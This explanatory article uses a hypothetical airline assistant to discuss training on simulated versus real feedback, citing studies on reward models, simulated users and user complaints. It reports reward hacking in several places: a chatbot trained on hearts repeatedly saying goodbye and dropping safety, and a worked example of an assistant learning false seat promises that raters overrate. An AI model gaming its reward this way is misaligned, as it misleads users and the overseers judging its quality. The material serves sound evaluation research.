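Role-players also cost more than a language model. At £12 an hour, 2,100 ten-minute sessions come to about £4,200 in wages. If their only benefit were to replace responses from 22 more travellers, the airline would have paid about £190 per traveller replaced. At the reply and consent rates assumed earlier, recruiting those 22 travellers would take about 150 extra invitations. An airline that already has the role-players' answers should use them with the optimal weight, but one that hasn't collected them and has enough real customers to ask would do better to send the invitations.

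## Training on corrected feedback and checking that the correction still holds

With its 100 pairs, the airline could correct the role-players' 80% to about 67%. That correction to the average doesn't help if the airline now wants to train the assistant on the role-players' ratings so that more travellers are satisfied.

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between two replies to the same request. The standard formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

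P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. As in a ranking, an error that is the same for every reply cancels out, so correcting it changes nothing. To improve training, the airline has to know which replies role-players overrate more than others.

Training also changes which replies the assistant writes. Say 2% of its replies promise a seat on a flight that is full. Role-players, who never reach the gate, rate these replies 5, and travellers would rate them 1. Across all replies, the error averages only 0.08 points. Now the airline trains in rounds. In each round the assistant writes four replies to every request, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the assistant learns to write like the picks. If a false promise always wins and the assistant copies the picks exactly, this happens:

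| Rounds of training | Replies with a false promise | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 28% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.9 |

A correction measured before training would still subtract 0.08. Real training is less extreme, because false promises won't always score highest and developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from where it started. But it still pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model overrates, which researchers call over-optimisation.

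### Three ways to use real feedback in training

The airline could reweight the role-players' comparisons. Hard tasks made up half of the simulated sessions but 70% of real use, so each comparison on a hard task would count 1.4 times and each one on an easy task 0.6 times. The reward model would then fit hard tasks better, but it would still learn to score false promises highly, because reweighting doesn't change the role-players' preference for them.

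Alternatively, the airline could train the reward model on the role-players' comparisons and then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of comparisons by travellers. The model could then learn to give low scores to false promises, which travellers hate, provided the travellers' comparisons include some. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons would contain about 40 replies with false promises. It would make sense to add replies that the reward model scores unusually highly after each round of training, since further training will produce more of them. There seems to be no published test of either method on role-players' ratings.

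Real comparisons are scarce, so developers often use people's reactions instead. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that reactions have the same selection bias as button presses, and that a missing reaction doesn't mean the answer failed, because a user may like an answer without copying it. The paper argues that earlier methods can't handle both problems at once.

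Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But a stranded traveller is unlikely to let an airline film his eyes, and he may read less patiently than paid workers do.

The third option is to keep separate reward models for simulated and real feedback and choose how much weight each gets. The developer can then see when one score rises while the other falls. Meta has tried this with live users.

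### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to come back. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot would probably both give hearts and come back.

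Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They tested it on 10 versions of the chatbot, none of them directly trained to earn hearts. The reward model scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta observed in A/B tests.

If the 10 points were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Successive versions of one product are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Meta also withheld the underlying values, so outsiders can't tell how much the versions differed. Han and colleagues caution that some signals are much harder to predict, especially slow ones such as whether users stay.

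Meta then trained the chatbot with three reward models. Two learned from expert annotators, one about helpfulness and one about safety, and the third was the heart model. Each scored replies to its own set of prompts. Meta kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. It then tested each resulting version on at least a million prompts from real users.

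| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 19%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (19% to 37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The intervals should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even when the same person sent several.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned this pattern, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

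The heart model correctly predicted that the third version would get more hearts, but more hearts did not necessarily mean a better chatbot. The correlation of 0.95 could not have shown this problem, because nobody had trained those 10 versions to earn hearts. Feedback from real use is as open to over-optimisation as feedback from role-players, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT‑4o on users' clicks.

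Separate reward models limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions, partly because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, which should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye too early.

### Training with simulated users

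Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users, using ratings from other language models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer assistants trained this way.

The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the simulated user. The first simulated user was a larger model instructed to play a person with a certain goal. The second was the same larger model after training on messages that real people wrote in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Two language models that knew the user's goal scored each conversation from 0 to 10.

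Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online. Each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it with two assistants for at least five turns. At every turn the participant saw both replies, picked the better one and continued from there. Each pair of assistants got at least 450 choices from at least 90 people.

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
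|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model | Untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the model of real users | Untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the model of real users | Trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

So training with the role-playing model produced no improvement that people could detect, although the interval leaves room for a small one.

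During development, however, the two assistants scored almost the same when they talked to the role-playing model. The assistant trained with that model scored 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training, and the one trained with the model of real users scored 88.7. The difference appeared only when both talked to the model of real users, where the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. A developer should therefore test an assistant with a simulated user that had no part in its training.

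The judges' scoring may also be part of the problem, and a more realistic simulated user wouldn't fix that. Even in conversations with the model of real users, the judges scored the assistant trained on role-play 12 points higher than the untrained one (72.9 against 60.9), but people had no clear preference between the two.

Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing model by starting with a real person's first message or by giving it a personality trait such as impatience. Both changes helped on WildBench, an automatic test, but the assistant trained with the model of real users still won 58.5% of comparisons with the best alternative. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, but a larger model of real users did. WildBench somewhat favours the model of real users because both draw on WildChat. The advantage of training with that model was largest in creative writing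 and absent in maths and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of how the conversation went.

The participants were paid and may have had no use for a blog post, so this doesn't prove success in real use. But it suggests that an airline can train its simulated customers on logs of real chats, with personal details removed, and doesn't need to ask anyone for a rating. The airline would have to update the simulated customers as the assistant improves, because people write differently to an assistant that understands them.

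### Are users' complaints worth training on?

Chat logs also contain complaints, and two studies reached different conclusions about how useful these are. In the earlier one, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to replace ones that users had complained about, either with the complaint included or from the request alone. The researchers trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. Training on the replies written with the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on the harder WildBench.

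Training on praise could also teach the model to break its own safety rules, because some users praised it for going along with harmful requests.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that the problem is how researchers judge the results. The researchers had two models revise 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. The judge seemed to favour changes of style, and did worst on mistakes that a similar model couldn't correct without help.

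A language model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on errors the researchers had planted). The study revised replies but didn't train a model. A biased judge can't fully explain the earlier results, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and complaints helped on one of them.

Complaints probably help a model repair a particular reply, but it is still unclear whether training on them makes a better assistant. Many also reflect personal preferences. The later study set aside about half of them, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. An airline that trains on complaints should ask travellers whether the new version is better, because an automatic judge could miss the improvement.

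### Fixing the correction before the experiment

The airline's old pairs couldn't tell it whether a 12-point correction would hold for a new version. Meta has tested this kind of correction on later releases, though for engagement and not for satisfaction. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, predict the result of an A/B test before any user sees the new version:

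1. A model learns from past conversations to estimate whether a user will return within six hours.
2. Each new version of the assistant replies to the same 4,832 saved cases, and the model scores the replies.
3. A formula converts the difference from the current version's score into a predicted change in engagement. It has four inputs, including whether the new version belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability.
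4. The researchers freeze the formula. They record each prediction with its interval, and later add the A/B result with its own interval.

The system predicts a rise or a fall only if the interval around its prediction excludes zero. After the freeze, Li and colleagues checked it on 113 comparisons from eight experiments, following a first batch of 90.

| | Raw score | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|
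| Predictions of a rise or fall | 72 | 75 |
| Confirmed by the A/B test | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite to the A/B test | 31 | 0 |
| A/B test inconclusive | 17 | 17 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers. In these, 31 of the raw score's 32 predictions had the wrong sign, while all 33 of the formula's were right. The same reversal had appeared in all 22 cases in the first batch. Without the input for the model's tier, the formula would have made the same mistakes. Evidently, a score that predicts correctly for one model can predict the wrong sign for another.

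Most teams are usually choosing between two variants of the same model, so comparisons within a tier matter more to them. In the second batch, A/B tests confirmed 25 of the formula's 42 within-tier predictions and 23 of the raw score's 40, so the formula's advantage is uncertain.

Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment began, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards. They use the system to decide which versions to A/B test, and advise against using it to decide launches. A user who comes back within six hours may not have got what they needed the first time.

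### A routine for each release

The airline can keep the same kind of record for satisfaction. Before it collects any travellers' ratings of a new version, it should add to its dated note on the target the role-players' cards, pay and instructions, the correction formula, and the predicted result, all of which it could later be tempted to adjust. It should also decide by then how it will analyse the ratings, which Li and colleagues left until later.

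The airline should set aside some requests that it doesn't use to train the assistant or the reward model, and some pairs that it doesn't use to fit the correction. If it tests with language models, it should include at least one simulated user and one judge that weren't used to train the assistant. It should also collect travellers' ratings in an A/B test, because otherwise it could blame a new release for low ratings caused by a week of snowstorms.

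Not every change needs a full new sample.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model, or training on simulated feedback | Collect a full set of new pairs, because the old correction may have the wrong sign |
| New users, such as a launch in another country | Collect pairs from those users, even if the assistant is the same |
| More of a familiar task, such as refunds | Reweight the existing results |
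| A task the assistant couldn't do before | Collect pairs for that task |
| A new interface, such as voice, or a new place for the rating button | Collect new pairs, because different people may respond or rate differently |
| New instructions, pay or recruitment for role-players | Repeat the role-play on requests that travellers have already rated |
| Nothing obvious | Check a small sample every few months, because people's expectations change |

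The airline should stop a release in any of three cases:

- Travellers or staff find a serious problem from the list the airline drew up beforehand, whatever the ratings are.
- The real sample can't rule out an unacceptable fall in satisfaction. With 400 travellers on each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points. If the airline's limit is a fall of 10 points, a version as good as the old one will usually pass. A limit of 5 points would need about 1,600 travellers per version.
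- The simulated score rises while travellers' satisfaction clearly falls. The airline should then also stop training on that score until it knows why.

An unusually large rise in the simulated score is a reason to read some conversations before continuing, as Meta learned with its Instagram characters. Counting common phrases can also help, since it would reveal habits like the Meta chatbot's constant goodbyes.

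After several releases, the record can show how far a correction carries over. Suppose the airline collected 400 pairs for each of five releases, and role-players were too positive by 12, 4, 19, 10 and 15 points. The average is 12 and the standard deviation 5.6. If the next release is like the last five, a 95% range for its gap is

12 ± 2.78 × 5.6 × √(1 + 1/5) = 12 ± 17 points

The old correction could therefore leave the airline's estimate wrong by up to 17 points, so the airline still has to ask travellers. If the gaps vary less across later releases, it could rely on the old correction for minor updates and collect full samples only for new models.
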